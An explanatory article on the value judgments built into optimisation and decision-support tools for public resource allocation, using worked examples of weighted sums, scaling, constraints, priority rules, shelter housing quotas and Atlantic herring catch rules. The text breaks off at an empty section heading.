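# Whose trade-offs are built into AI and optimisation tools for allocating public resources

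## What does a decision-support optimiser do, and where does it need a value judgment?

Public bodies decide how many fish a fleet may catch, which power stations a region needs and which stretches of land or sea to protect. Many of them use software for this, including decision-support tools, which compare or propose plans but leave the formal decision to an official or public body. Some of these tools are optimisers, which search a large number of possible plans for those that score best on a numerical measure. A computer can do the searching, but people have to choose the measure. They also have to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another, because a plan that is excellent for fishing income is seldom excellent for wildlife as well.

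Decision-support optimisers use mathematics from operations research and decision science. *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting* (2013) describes the aim of decision science as helping people make the best decision "in pursuit of a stated objective". Someone therefore has to state the objective before the mathematics can be applied.

### A bay with three fishing grounds

An invented case shows the parts of an optimiser. A coastal authority manages a bay with three fishing grounds, North, Middle and South, and can close each one to fishing or leave it open. All three contain seagrass, a habitat that bottom trawling damages. Boats earn £200,000 a year in North and £400,000 in each of the other two. The seagrass covers 30 hectares in North, 20 in Middle and 50 in South. For simplicity, suppose that boats shut out of one ground earn nothing extra elsewhere.

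*Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), which came out of a 2022 workshop at Harvard, defines a decision problem by an objective, the actions available over time and a model of what those actions do. In the bay, the actions are the eight possible combinations of closures, and the model is simple addition. The two objectives, or quantities the tool tries to raise or lower, are fishing income and the area of seagrass protected.

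| Grounds closed | Fishing income (£ thousand a year) | Seagrass protected (hectares) | A plan that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| North | 800 | 30 | – |
| Middle | 600 | 20 | North |
| South | 600 | 50 | – |
| North and Middle | 400 | 50 | South |
| North and South | 400 | 80 | – |
| Middle and South | 200 | 70 | North and South |
| All three | 0 | 100 | – |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Closing North, for example, dominates closing Middle because it leaves the boats with more income and protects more seagrass. Five of the eight plans are not dominated by any other. They form the Pareto front, the set of plans for which any gain on one objective means a loss on another. A person can find the front on paper when there are only eight plans, but a hundred grounds would give about 10<sup>30</sup>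 combinations, which is why authorities use software.

The authority cannot use the survey figures to narrow its choice any further. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* that any two different points on the front involve a trade-off, so choosing between them requires information about preferences. Some methods collect that information before the search, some after it, and some a little at a time during it.

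Asking beforehand usually means fixing a weight, the number that determines how much one objective counts against another. The weight goes into an objective function, the formula that turns a plan's results into the score the tool maximises or minimises. For the bay it could be:

score = income + *w* × hectares of seagrass protected

With income in thousands of pounds a year, *w* is the yearly income, also in thousands, that the authority would give up to protect one more hectare. If *w* is 5, the best score is 1,000 and belongs to the plan that closes nothing. If *w* is 10, closing North and South wins with 400 + 10 × 80 = 1,200. At 25 the winner is closing the whole bay, with 2,500. The survey data and the software are the same in all three runs. (The size of a weight also depends on the units and range of each objective, so nobody should read it as a plain statement of importance.)

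Real tools have more terms but usually take the same form. The UK civil service's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), gives it as V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + …, where each v rates a plan on one criterion, typically from 0 to 100, and the weights (w) add up to 1. Good performance on one criterion can then make up for poor performance on another.

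A constraint is a limit that every acceptable plan must meet, so it can't be traded off against other goals in this way. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, gives legal requirements, ethical standards, social acceptability and timing as examples. Suppose the law requires the authority to protect at least half of the bay's seagrass. The analyst can then drop *w* and look for the plan with the highest income among those that protect at least 50 hectares, which is to close South alone. If the law required 30 per cent, the answer would be to close North alone. The authority has to accept the limit it is given, but legislators who chose 50 per cent over 30 gave up £200,000 of fishing income a year to protect 20 more hectares, whether or not anyone calculated this.

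People also tend to trust the top score too much. At a weight of 8.5, closing North and South scores 1,080 and closing North alone scores 1,055, about 2 per cent less. Closing North alone is then a near-optimal alternative, meaning a feasible plan (one that meets all the constraints) that scores slightly worse than the best on the modelled objective and may be better on others. For example, South may be the only ground that the smallest boats can reach in winter, and an official who knew that might well accept the lower score to keep South open.

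### Questions for evidence and questions for people

Divers can measure seagrass, landing records show what boats earn in each ground, and biologists can estimate how fast seagrass recovers once trawling stops and how uncertain that estimate is. These facts don't determine how many pounds a hectare of seagrass is worth, whether a pound earned by a family boat should count the same as a pound earned by a company trawler, or how large a risk of losing the seagrass is acceptable. Economists can ask residents what they would pay to keep it, but using the answers to set the weight on seagrass means choosing to count these residents' valuations, and to count them in proportion to what they are willing to pay.

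*Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake in birds* (2024), a paper on software for judging how many wild birds people can safely take, also divides every conservation decision into predicting outcomes, which is the scientists' part, and valuing them, which falls to society or a decision-maker who represents it. Structured decision making, a method wildlife agencies use, has separate steps for the two. *Using Decision Science for Monitoring Threatened Western Snowy Plovers to Inform Recovery* (2021) lists five steps: frame the problem, state the objectives, identify alternatives, predict their consequences and evaluate the trade-offs. Predicting consequences takes evidence, but someone's values are needed to state the objectives and evaluate the trade-offs.

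The Government Analysis Function sets separate rules for who supplies performance estimates and who supplies value judgments. Estimates of how well each option performs should come from objective evidence or, failing that, from subject experts. Preferences and weights come from "decision stakeholders", a group appointed for the purpose, and analysts should not rely on this group for performance estimates. Everyone else can influence the result only through the decision stakeholders. One person may be both a subject expert and a decision stakeholder.

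In practice, technical choices and value judgments are harder to separate than the rule implies. A biologist may propose measuring habitat in hectares of seagrass simply because the data exist, but that measure leaves out a bare sandbank where terns feed. The Harvard workshop's participants describe the general problem as a gap between the real-world outcomes people want and the mathematical objective a system optimises. They add that studies of conservation policy often track land cover because it is easy to measure, even though conservationists care about species. The choice of measure looks technical, but it can change a plan as much as the choice of weights does.

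Once the authority accepts that it needs people's values, it has to obtain them through elicitation, which is any structured method of getting people to state their priorities or weights. People will give different answers. Suppose a fishing association sets *w* at 5 and a conservation charity sets it at 25. The average, 15, leads to closing North and South, a plan that would not follow from either party's own weight. A vote or a negotiation might lead to a different plan. Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, including what such rules can and cannot achieve.

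### From commission to decision

The UK government has documented its official process for analysis, which shows where these judgments are made. The *AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's manual on the quality of government analysis, assigns four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and sets its requirements, and an analyst designs it and carries it out. An assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, checks the work, and an approver scrutinises what the analyst and assurer have done.

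For the bay, the commissioner might be the authority's head of marine planning. The work begins with scoping, when the commissioner and analyst agree on the question, its boundaries and its constraints, and the commissioner signs a specification. Income and seagrass become the two objectives at this stage, and anything nobody mentions, such as jobs in the fish market, is left out. In the design stage, the analyst chooses the data, the measure of habitat and the form of the score. The analysis is then run and checked, and the results go to the approver and commissioner. Contractors may do much of this work, but the commissioning department remains accountable for its quality.

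The *Green Book* adds the steps that connect the analysis to a decision. Officials set out why government should act and what it wants to achieve, draw up a long list of options, cut it to a shortlist, compare the shortlisted options in detail and identify a preferred one. They then present it in advice to politicians or other decision-makers. In the detailed comparison, officials express costs and benefits in pounds wherever possible, and a price per hectare plays the same role as *w* in the bay example.

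The AQuA Book distinguishes verification, which tests whether the work meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. An assurer can verify that the program maximises income plus 8.5 times the hectares without anyone having asked why the number is 8.5. Under the book's guidance, analysts should also keep an assumptions log that records each assumption, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. Recording the weight there lets others trace who chose it, which they can't do if it appears only in the code without comment.

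### Which of these tools are AI?

People call quite different kinds of planning tools "AI", and many of them contain no machine learning. A mathematical programme expresses the objectives and constraints as equations and inequalities, and a solver then finds the best plan, often with a proof that no better one exists. A simulation works out what would happen under a proposed plan. It doesn't search for plans itself, though an optimiser can call it thousands of times. Evolutionary search starts with a batch of more or less random plans, then alters and recombines the better ones over many rounds. It yields an approximate Pareto front when the problem is too complex for an exact solver.

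It is unclear under EU law whether optimisation tools count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude systems that speed up or approximate traditional optimisation, even if they use machine learning to do so. A program that picks closures for the bay could plausibly fall on either side. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response to the first version, objected to the paragraph on optimisation, among others.

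The Commission distinguishes explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which an observer can only deduce from the system's behaviour or assumptions and which may arise from its training data. For trade-offs, this distinction matters more than the label. A reader of the bay's formula can find *w* and dispute it. A program that has learned from past closure decisions still contains the same trade-off, but it is spread over parameters that nobody set by hand.

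Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In the bay, the program could run through thousands of simulated decades, opening or closing grounds each year based on the latest seagrass survey, until it had a rule for responding to any survey result. The reward would be the yearly score, so someone would still have to supply *w*, and the rule would be only as good as the simulation.

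Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, are a recent addition and can be used at several stages. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) use one to draft the objectives, the options and a first simulation from stakeholders' own descriptions, with researchers checking each step. In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) uses one to turn a request such as "a bit more seagrass, if it doesn't cost the boats much" into solver settings and then explain the resulting plan. Because the translation is sometimes wrong, Ceyhan wants users to be able to see and correct the settings.

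A more radical use is to have language models play the stakeholders and state the weights. This is quick, whereas eliciting weights from people is slow and hard to repeat. Boresta and colleagues conclude that such weights need an audit before anyone optimises with them, and point out that there is no outside reference to check them against. Their audit tests whether the weights are stable and respond sensibly to circumstances, but not whether real patients or fishers would agree with them, which matters more for a public decision.

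### What officials get to see

The people who develop and recommend these methods mostly present them as aids. Pei and colleagues consider language models better suited to that role than to planning on their own, and the Government Analysis Function describes multi-criteria analysis as a tool to help decision-makers rather than a comprehensive solution. An official can refuse a recommendation, but the Commission treats one that takes effect automatically as a decision, so a tool is an aid only if the official has a real opportunity to refuse. Even then, the official can choose only among the plans presented, and the tool's design strongly influences which plans those are.

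Even the seemingly harmless step of deleting dominated plans can remove a good option if a criterion is missing. Closing Middle alone is worse than closing North on both income and seagrass, so an analyst would delete it. But if porpoises calve in Middle, that plan may be the best of the eight for protecting them, a criterion nobody entered. The Government Analysis Function gives a similar warning with a fictional example in which two options look inferior on every criterion, but removing them would be premature because cost is not among the criteria.

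The type of score also matters. Ceyhan shows that the outcomes available to a user depend on the scoring methods built into the tool and on how well the solver handles them, and that a weighted sum generally misses part of the Pareto front. Closing South alone is on the front, but it does not come first at any value of *w*, because it needs a weight above 10 to outscore closing North and a weight below about 6.7 to outscore closing both North and South. A 50 per cent target, however, would select this plan.

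The UK government advises officials to shortlist around five options, so that decision-makers face "genuine choices rather than a single pre-determined outcome". The five typically include the current arrangement, the minimum that would meet the objectives, a favoured option, and a more and a less ambitious version of it. A tool set to return the highest score would give the authority's members only one plan. If the authority's objective were to protect at least 30 hectares and it favoured closing North and South, officials following the government's advice could show members all five plans on the bay's front, including closing South alone.

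## How do weights, scales and limits decide which plan wins?

In the bay, the weight was an explicit price per hectare of seagrass. Many scoring tools set such a price without showing it, because they convert every objective to a common scale before applying the weights. An official who enters "income 50 per cent, habitat 50 per cent" has put a price on habitat, but can't tell what it is without knowing how the tool converted the two objectives.

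### The price behind a percentage

A common conversion is min-max scaling. On each objective, the best plan on the list scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. With two objectives the whole formula is:

score = *a* × (income − lowest income) ÷ (highest income − lowest income) + *b* × (habitat − lowest habitat) ÷ (highest habitat − lowest habitat)

The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1. An extra unit of income raises the score by *a* divided by the income range, and an extra unit of habitat raises it by *b* divided by the habitat range. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the amount of habitat that makes up for losing one unit of income:

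price of one unit of income = (*a* ÷ *b*) × (habitat range ÷ income range)

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this kind of quantity a value trade-off. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) point out that it never changes in a weighted sum. Their paper, *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, reviews ways to combine many indicators into one number. With a constant trade-off, the last surviving patch of habitat is exchanged for other benefits at the same rate as a patch when a hundred remain.

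Suppose an official compares plans A, B and C by scaling income and habitat by their ranges and giving them equal weights. Income runs from 4 to 10 and habitat from 40 to 90, so a unit of income is worth 50 ÷ 6, or 8.3, units of habitat, and plan B wins. Someone then adds plan D, which is worse than every other plan on both objectives. This widens the income range to 7 and the habitat range to 90. A unit of income is now worth 90 ÷ 7, or 12.9, units of habitat, and plan A wins instead.

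| Plan | Income | Habitat | Score, plans A to C only | Score with D added | Score with E added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | **0.72** | 0.50 |
| B | 7 | 70 | **0.55** | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| C | 4 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | **0.66** |
| D | 3 | 0 | – | 0.00 | – |
| E | 1 | 91 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Price of a unit of income, in habitat | | | 8.3 | 12.9 | 5.7 |

The gaps between the plans explain why the winner changes. Moving from B to A gains 3 units of income and loses 30 of habitat, which is worthwhile only if a unit of income is worth more than 10 of habitat. Moving from B to C gives up 3 units of income for 20 of habitat, which is worthwhile only if a unit of income is worth less than 6.7 of habitat. Plan B therefore wins when a unit of income is worth between 6.7 and 10 units of habitat, and "equal weights" can mean a value inside that range, above it or below it.

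Deleting dominated plans before scaling would remove D but not E, which is on the Pareto front. E protects slightly more habitat than C and earns almost nothing. Adding E makes C the winner, even though E comes joint last.

Dias, Silva and Alçada-Almeida, in *Multi-criteria Environmental Performance Assessment with an Additive Model*, call such a switch a rank reversal. With a weighted sum, they note, it can happen only when the plan that someone adds or removes has the highest or lowest value on some objective. They also report a disagreement over whether it is a flaw, since some researchers hold that a comparison with the extra plan is relevant information. That defence may work for E, which at least shows how much income the last unit of habitat would cost. It is hard to see how it works for D. (A similar demand, that an irrelevant option should not alter the choice between two others,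 is one of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on collective decisions.)

### Swing weights and fixed scales

The UK government's guidance for officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls for swing weighting. People weight each objective by how much the difference between the worst and best plans on that objective matters to them, rather than by how important the objective is in general. In the guidance's example of buying a family car, safety is plainly important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

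HM Treasury's *Green Book* (2026) accepts this method for narrowing a long list of options, and recommends against simple "weighting and scoring". One reason for the distinction is that people who stated importance weights directly ignored the range in both experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*.

In the example, adding D increases the swing in habitat from 50 to 90 but the swing in income only from 6 to 7. An official who still thinks a unit of income is worth 8.3 units of habitat has to cut the income weight from 0.50 to about 0.39. B then wins again, by 0.70 to 0.66. An analyst can make this correction with simple arithmetic if someone recorded the 8.3-to-1 trade-off as well as the percentage weights.

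Another remedy is to fix the ends of each scale before anyone draws up the plans. The Government Analysis Function calls this a global scale, as opposed to a local scale, whose ends come from the options themselves. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* argues for global scales because local ones tend to magnify small differences. On a fixed scale, neither D nor E can change the ranking of the other plans. But if the weights stay equal, the choice of ends still determines how much habitat a unit of income is worth. With income running from 0 to 12 and habitat from 0 to 100, a unit of income is worth 8.3 units of habitat and B wins. If the income scale stops at 10, a unit of income is worth 10 units of habitat and A and B tie.

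Small errors in the scores can matter as much as the weights. In a worked example in the UK guidance, a modest change of weights puts option C ahead of option A, by 83 points to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in the original table of scores and 80 in the tables that apply the weights, which looks like a slip. If C had scored 40, A would have stayed ahead under the new weights, by 82.5 to 75.

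### Compromises that no weights can select

Some plans lose at every weight. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on income and habitat. If income has weight *a* and habitat has weight 1 − *a*, their totals are 10*a*, 10(1 − *a*) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third plan never wins. No other plan dominates it, and it is the only one that gives both sides something, but an official could run the tool with a thousand weights and never see it. In the bay, closing South alone also lost at every weight.

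If each plan is a point on a chart with income on one axis and habitat on the other, the weights set the slope of a straight line. The solver moves this line outwards and picks the last plan it touches, so no choice of weights can select a plan that lies behind the line joining its neighbours. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that if the whole front, the outer edge formed by the best plans, curves inwards, weights can find only its two ends. It warns against relying on weights when the front's shape isn't known in advance. *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning* (2024) describes the same worst case for models trained on several goals at once.

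Weighted sums can miss plans even when the front is perfectly straight. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) includes a test problem with such a front and proves that weighted sums reach at most three points on it, even with infinitely many choices of weights, if each choice returns one plan. Unequal weights always select one of the front's two ends. Equal weights make every plan on the front tie, and the solver returns one of them.

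Whether this is a defect depends on what the official values. An official who would trade income for habitat at one constant rate loses nothing by missing (4, 4), because one of the extremes is better whatever that rate is. But a constant rate is a strong assumption when a plan would wipe out a fishery or a habitat, and people who reject it need another way to find the compromise.

### Limits, reference points and open searches

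The simplest way is a constraint. If every plan must score at least 3 on both objectives, only (4, 4) is left. The judgment then lies in choosing the limit, which works like a weight that is enormous up to the limit and zero beyond it. In the bay, any seagrass target from 51 to 80 hectares leads to the same plan, which is to close North and South. A target of 81 hectares requires closing the whole bay, which costs the boats another £400,000 a year.

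An analyst can work out how much income a limit costs by running the tool again with the limit slightly looser or tighter and comparing the highest income attainable each time. Economists call the change in income per unit of the limit a shadow price. Official procedure does not always call for this calculation. Under HM Treasury rules, an option that breaks a constraint should not reach the shortlist, and only shortlisted options receive a detailed analysis of costs and benefits. The Government Analysis Function also lets analysts screen out options by setting absolute minimums, but cautions them against making the acceptable range narrower than necessary.

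Some tools lower a plan's score for breaking a limit instead of ruling the plan out. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a method that converts each violation into a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weighted score by it. Suppose a plan scores 100 but slightly exceeds its emissions cap, so the tool applies a factor of 0.9. Its final score is 90, and it beats a compliant plan that scores 85. The tool has traded compliance with the cap against the plan's other benefits, at a rate that depends on the penalty curve the programmer chose.

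A reference point is a set of desired levels, one for each objective, and the tool looks for the plan that comes closest to it. Ceyhan observes that people often find such levels easier to interpret than weights, and that with a suitable scoring function and an exact solver this approach can reach every plan on the front. Someone must choose both the desired levels and how to measure closeness. Suppose the reference point for the three plans above is (10, 10). The compromise falls 6 short on both objectives, while each extreme falls 10 short on one and meets the other. An extreme wins if the tool adds up the shortfalls (10 against 12), but the compromise wins if the tool compares only the largest shortfall (6 against 10). Dias and colleagues list both measures among the usual options, along with straight-line distance, under which the compromise also wins. A user may choose the reference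 point carefully without knowing which measure the software applies.

Evolutionary search can compare plans by dominance alone, without weights or reference points. Neither extreme dominates (4, 4), so the search keeps that compromise. This postpones the trade-off until someone picks one of the non-dominated plans. It also gives more influence to whoever chose the objectives, because the objectives determine which plans dominate others. Dominance settles few comparisons, as Dias and colleagues note, and each added objective gives a plan another chance to be best at something. A search with ten objectives may leave officials with thousands of plans, and the software's designers then have to decide which to display.

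### Choices that come before the weights

Leaving out an objective gives it a weight of zero, and testing the other weights will not reveal the omission. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research which found that firms often judge options by too few criteria, and that a wider set leads to better decisions.

For the objectives that remain, someone has to decide how quickly extra gains lose their value. A value function is a curve that converts performance on one objective into points. In an example from the Government Analysis Function, an emergency call service gains 50 points when its capacity rises from 80 to 100 calls an hour, but only about 10 when it rises from 180 to 200. Under min-max scaling, both improvements would earn the same points.

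The shape of the curve that converts performance into points can change which plan wins. If points grow with the square root of performance, the plans (10, 0) and (0, 10) each earn about 3.2 points on one objective and none on the other, while the compromise plan, (4, 4), earns 2 on both. With equal weights, the compromise now wins by 2 to 1.6, and it stays ahead for any income weight between about 0.37 and 0.63. The plans are still compared by a weighted sum, but whoever chose this curve decided that the first few units of each good are worth more than the last few.

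Another way to protect weak objectives is to replace the sum itself. The review by da Silva Vieira and colleagues sets out a family of formulas, the generalised means, that runs from full compensation to none:

score = (*a* × income<sup>*p*</sup> + *b* × habitat<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this formula is the weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which the United Nations uses in its Human Development Index. As *p* falls without limit, it becomes the minimum, so a plan's score is its worst result. Under a geometric mean with equal weights, one unit of habitat is worth four units of income in a plan with 8 units of income and 2 of habitat, but only one unit of income in a plan with 5 of each. A good counts for more as it becomes scarcer, which is closer to the way many people think about a last remaining habitat.

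These formulas also depend on the scale. Under min-max scaling, the plan that does worst on an objective scores zero on it, and a single zero makes the plan's geometric mean zero. Plans A and C would both get zero overall, although A protects 40 units of habitat. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise setting vetoes explicitly so that they do not arise by accident like this.

The same review tests how much the formula matters by ranking ten fictitious countries on five indicators with 17 methods. Of the 16 alternatives to a plain average, 13 produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The big disagreements were over two countries with very lopsided results, and came mainly from methods that derive their weights from the data. This is reassuring for comparisons of fairly balanced options, but less so for optimisers, because the plans at the ends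 of a Pareto front are lopsided by construction.

### Adding up over people and years

Most objectives are already totals when they enter the formula, and somebody chose how to add them up. Suppose a town of 900 people and a village of 100 are 30 kilometres apart, and there is money for one clinic. The goal of "improving access to health care" could mean shortening the average journey, shortening the longest journey, or increasing the number of people who live within a set distance of the clinic. Building in the town gives the lowest average, 3 kilometres. Building halfway cuts the longest journey to 15 kilometres but raises the average to 15. A planner who counts the people within 20 kilometres of the clinic will prefer the halfway site, and one who counts those within 10 kilometres will prefer the town.

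*Optimization-based strategic planning for geographical healthcare accessibility in developing countries* (Davila-Pena, Scaparra and den Hertog, 2026) reviews 56 studies of clinic planning, whose objectives include distance, coverage and cost. Fewer than half list equity among their criteria. Only four report that anyone put the results into practice, so there is little evidence of how the choice of objective has affected patients.

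If a tool has only a total, no choice of weights can make its results reflect how that total is distributed. A formula given only the fleet's total income can't distinguish a plan that spreads the income over fifty family boats from one that gives it to two companies. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues make the general point that a rule for combining indicators uses a single value for each, so analysts have to account for inequality when they measure the indicators. They can adjust each figure for inequality or report the worst-off group separately.

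Adding up costs and benefits over time also requires weights, which analysts usually set with a discount rate. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, officials multiply each year's costs and benefits by a standard factor.

### Strict priority

Officials who want to avoid trade-offs sometimes rank their objectives. In a strict priority (or lexicographic) order, the tool first finds the plans that do best on the top objective, then uses the second objective only to choose among those. This still sets a trade-off, and an extreme one, because no gain on a lower objective can make up for even a tiny loss on a higher one.

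Ceyhan's trials with the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway show how extreme it can be. In a case with 449 orders and 284 couriers, a plan with equal weights had 4 minutes of pickup delay and 368 minutes of delivery delay, both added up over all orders. Putting pickup delay strictly first removed the 4 minutes and raised delivery delay to 2,034 minutes. (The company's solver doesn't guarantee the best plan, so a better one might have done this at a lower cost.)

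The same trials produced the opposite mistake. A user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay, which meant giving delay strict priority. The language model instead gave it a weight of 0.8, so delay could still be traded off against other goals. When the user insisted, the model raised the weight to 0.9. It switched to a strict priority only when the user named the method.

### Rankings and quotas in public services

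Public services also apply priority orders to people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of doing this. In the model, an agency has *B* identical places, for example in permanent housing, and more than *B* people who need one. Policymakers divide these people into categories.

Under hierarchical prioritisation, everyone in the first category gets a place before anyone in the second, and so on down the list. If the places run out partway through a category, its members have equal chances of getting those that remain. Everyone below them gets nothing. Under weighted prioritisation, each category receives a fixed share of the places:

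chance for a person in category *i* = (*w<sub>i</sub>* ÷ sum of all weights) × *B* ÷ number of people in category *i*

The chance can't exceed 1, and any places left over in one category stay empty in the model. A weight here is a quota, unlike in the earlier formulas, where it was the rate at which one good is traded off against another.

Moon and Guha then calculate how each rule affects groups that the policy does not mention. They use October 2024 data on the shelter population of a large North American city and suppose that families have priority over single adults. Refugees and non-refugees have the same chance within each category, but refugees in the shelters are more likely to be in families, so they benefit from the rule. With 468 places, enough for 5 per cent of the shelter population, strict priority for families houses 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of the others,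 making refugees 26 per cent more likely to get a place. When families instead receive 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, the difference falls to 13 per cent.

The size of that improvement depends on the quotas, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily. By their formula, a family quota equal to families' share of the shelter population would give everyone the same chance and remove the gap. A quota of 100 per cent would reproduce the strict order as long as there were fewer places than families. The strict order guarantees that no single adult gets a place until every family has one, whereas any quota below 100 per cent leaves some places for single adults.

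Moon and Guha show that under a strict order, the ratio between two groups' chances can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. In their equations, the ratio stops changing once there are too few places to get past the first category. It then depends only on how common each group's members are in that category, and in the shelter data that comes to 26 per cent. A very large ratio therefore requires both a shortage and a group that is almost absent from the top category.

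They also argue that the choice of measure affects who notices a disparity. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another receive a place, and a slightly larger budget raises the figures to 41 and 2 per cent. The gap stays at 39 percentage points, but the first group goes from being 40 times as likely to receive a place to about 20 times as likely. In the shelter case, an official may consider a gap of 1.1 percentage points negligible, while a single man waiting for housing may care more that others are 26 per cent more likely to get it.

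The model covers one round of allocation and leaves out caseworkers' discretion. It also doesn't measure need, so it can't show whether the families would benefit more from the places than the single adults who go without. Moon and Guha do not claim that agencies should stop setting priorities. An agency with good reasons to rank families first could accept the 26 per cent, but it would first need to know the figure, which can't be worked out from the ranking alone.

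## Who sets the trade-offs in fisheries catch rules?

Fisheries managers often settle the trade-off between catching fish and leaving them in the sea years before they set a particular catch limit. They do this by adopting a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of fish abundance into a catch limit or fishing rate. When scientists update the estimate, every year or every few years, the formula gives a new limit without another debate about priorities. The best time to influence the trade-off is therefore when managers choose the formula.

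### From an estimate to a catch limit

A common kind of rule, used for Atlantic herring off the north-eastern United States, has three settings: a maximum fishing rate, a level of abundance below which the rate starts to fall, and a lower level at which fishing stops. The herring rule relies on two reference points that biologists estimate. One is F<sub>MSY</sub>, the fishing rate that gives the largest long-run average catch (the maximum sustainable yield). The other is the target, the weight of spawning fish the sea would hold at that rate.

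The maximum rate for herring is 80 per cent of F<sub>MSY</sub>. According to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, the rate falls in a straight line once the stock drops below 50 per cent of the target, and reaches zero at 10 per cent. Between those two levels the formula is:

fishing rate = 0.8 × F<sub>MSY</sub> × (stock as a percentage of the target − 10) ÷ 40

The Northeast Fisheries Science Center's *Atlantic Herring 2026 Management Track Assessment Report* (2026) estimates F<sub>MSY</sub> at 0.272, so the maximum rate is 0.218. At that rate, boats would each year take roughly a fifth of the fish fully exposed to their gear. The report projects 26,102 tonnes of spawning herring for 2026, which is 13.9 per cent of the 188,214-tonne target. The formula then gives a rate of 0.218 × 3.9 ÷ 40 = 0.021 for 2027, and boats would take about 2 per cent of the fully exposed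 fish.

A different cut-off would greatly change that result. If the line ran down to zero abundance instead of stopping at 10 per cent, the 2027 rate would be 0.060, nearly three times as high. With a cut-off at 30 per cent, the fishery would close. Choosing a cut-off means deciding how much income to give up to make a collapse less likely.

### Testing rules in a simulated sea

Management strategy evaluation is a way to test candidate rules in simulation against stated objectives before managers adopt one. The International Whaling Commission first developed it in the 1980s. Deroba, Gaichas and colleagues (2019), in *The dream and the reality*, describe the evaluation for herring. Each simulated year had five steps:

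1. The program calculated how many herring of each age were alive, given births, natural deaths and earlier fishing.
2. It added an error to that figure, because real managers have only an estimate of the stock.
3. The candidate rule turned the faulty estimate into a quota for the following year.
4. The simulated fleet caught roughly that quota.
5. Separate models used the results to work out what happened to predators and to the fleet's income.

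The team ran 100 simulations of each rule, each covering 150 years, in eight scenarios. The scenarios combined high or low productivity, fast or slow growth, and stock assessments that were either right on average or 60 per cent too high. A rule that does well in all eight is a safer choice than one that works only if a particular scenario is true.

The team tested 5,460 candidate rules in about 4.4 million simulations. Ten maximum rates and 136 pairs of thresholds made 1,360 versions of the three-setting rule, and the team tried each version in four ways: with a new quota every year, every three years, every five years, or every three years with no change larger than 15 per cent. The other 20 rules kept the catch constant, half of them with a cap on the fishing rate.

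In this procedure, people make the value judgments when they choose what to measure and which rules to test, and again when they compare the results. Unlike an optimiser, the procedure needs no weights and does not choose a rule. For example, Deroba and colleagues reported performance over the last 50 of the 150 years to show how each rule works in the long run, which gave no weight to catches in the first 100. People used to the Council's normal process mostly worry about the next one to three years, and managers eventually added short-term projections at their request.

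### Who came to the herring workshops

The New England Fishery Management Council, the political body responsible for federal fisheries in the region, asked for the evaluation in January 2016. It wanted a long-term rule that accounted for herring's role as food for other animals. About 35 boats fish for herring, but hundreds of people have an interest in the fish, including lobster fishers who use herring as bait, tuna anglers and whale-watching companies.

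*Integrating management strategy evaluation into fisheries management* (Feeney, Boelke and colleagues, 2019) describes how the New England Council involved stakeholders. Most earlier evaluations had worked with selected representatives, who for South African hake and New Zealand rock lobster were quota holders and their industry associations. The Council let anyone attend because the subject was contentious and the public would have distrusted a closed group. Federal law also required its meetings to be public.

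The first workshop, in May 2016, drew 64 people. Organisers asked the managers who attended to stay in "listen-only mode" so that the public could lead the discussion. Nobody had to reach a consensus or rank the recommendations. The workshop produced a range of objectives and 14 performance metrics, such as how much the catch varies from year to year, and the managers later approved them. The scientists reported results on all 14, although they expected some to be uninformative.

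The second workshop, in December 2016, drew 65 people, about half of whom had been at the first. Their task was to say which results they would accept, so that the Council could reduce 5,460 rules to a manageable number. They ran out of time, and the Council's deadlines ruled out a third workshop. The managers therefore narrowed the rules themselves, with advice from their technical and advisory bodies at public meetings. As a result, the public had considerable influence over what the simulation measured but much less over which rules were kept.

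Feedback forms from the two workshops are consistent with this. On a five-point scale, respondents gave 4.1 and 4.5 to the statement that they had enough opportunity to provide input, but only 3.3 and 3.2 to the statement that the workshop had accomplished its goals. Only 15 and 19 people filled in the forms, which organisers collected at the end, so the results probably leave out anyone who had left early.

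### Exaggeration, confusion and early departures

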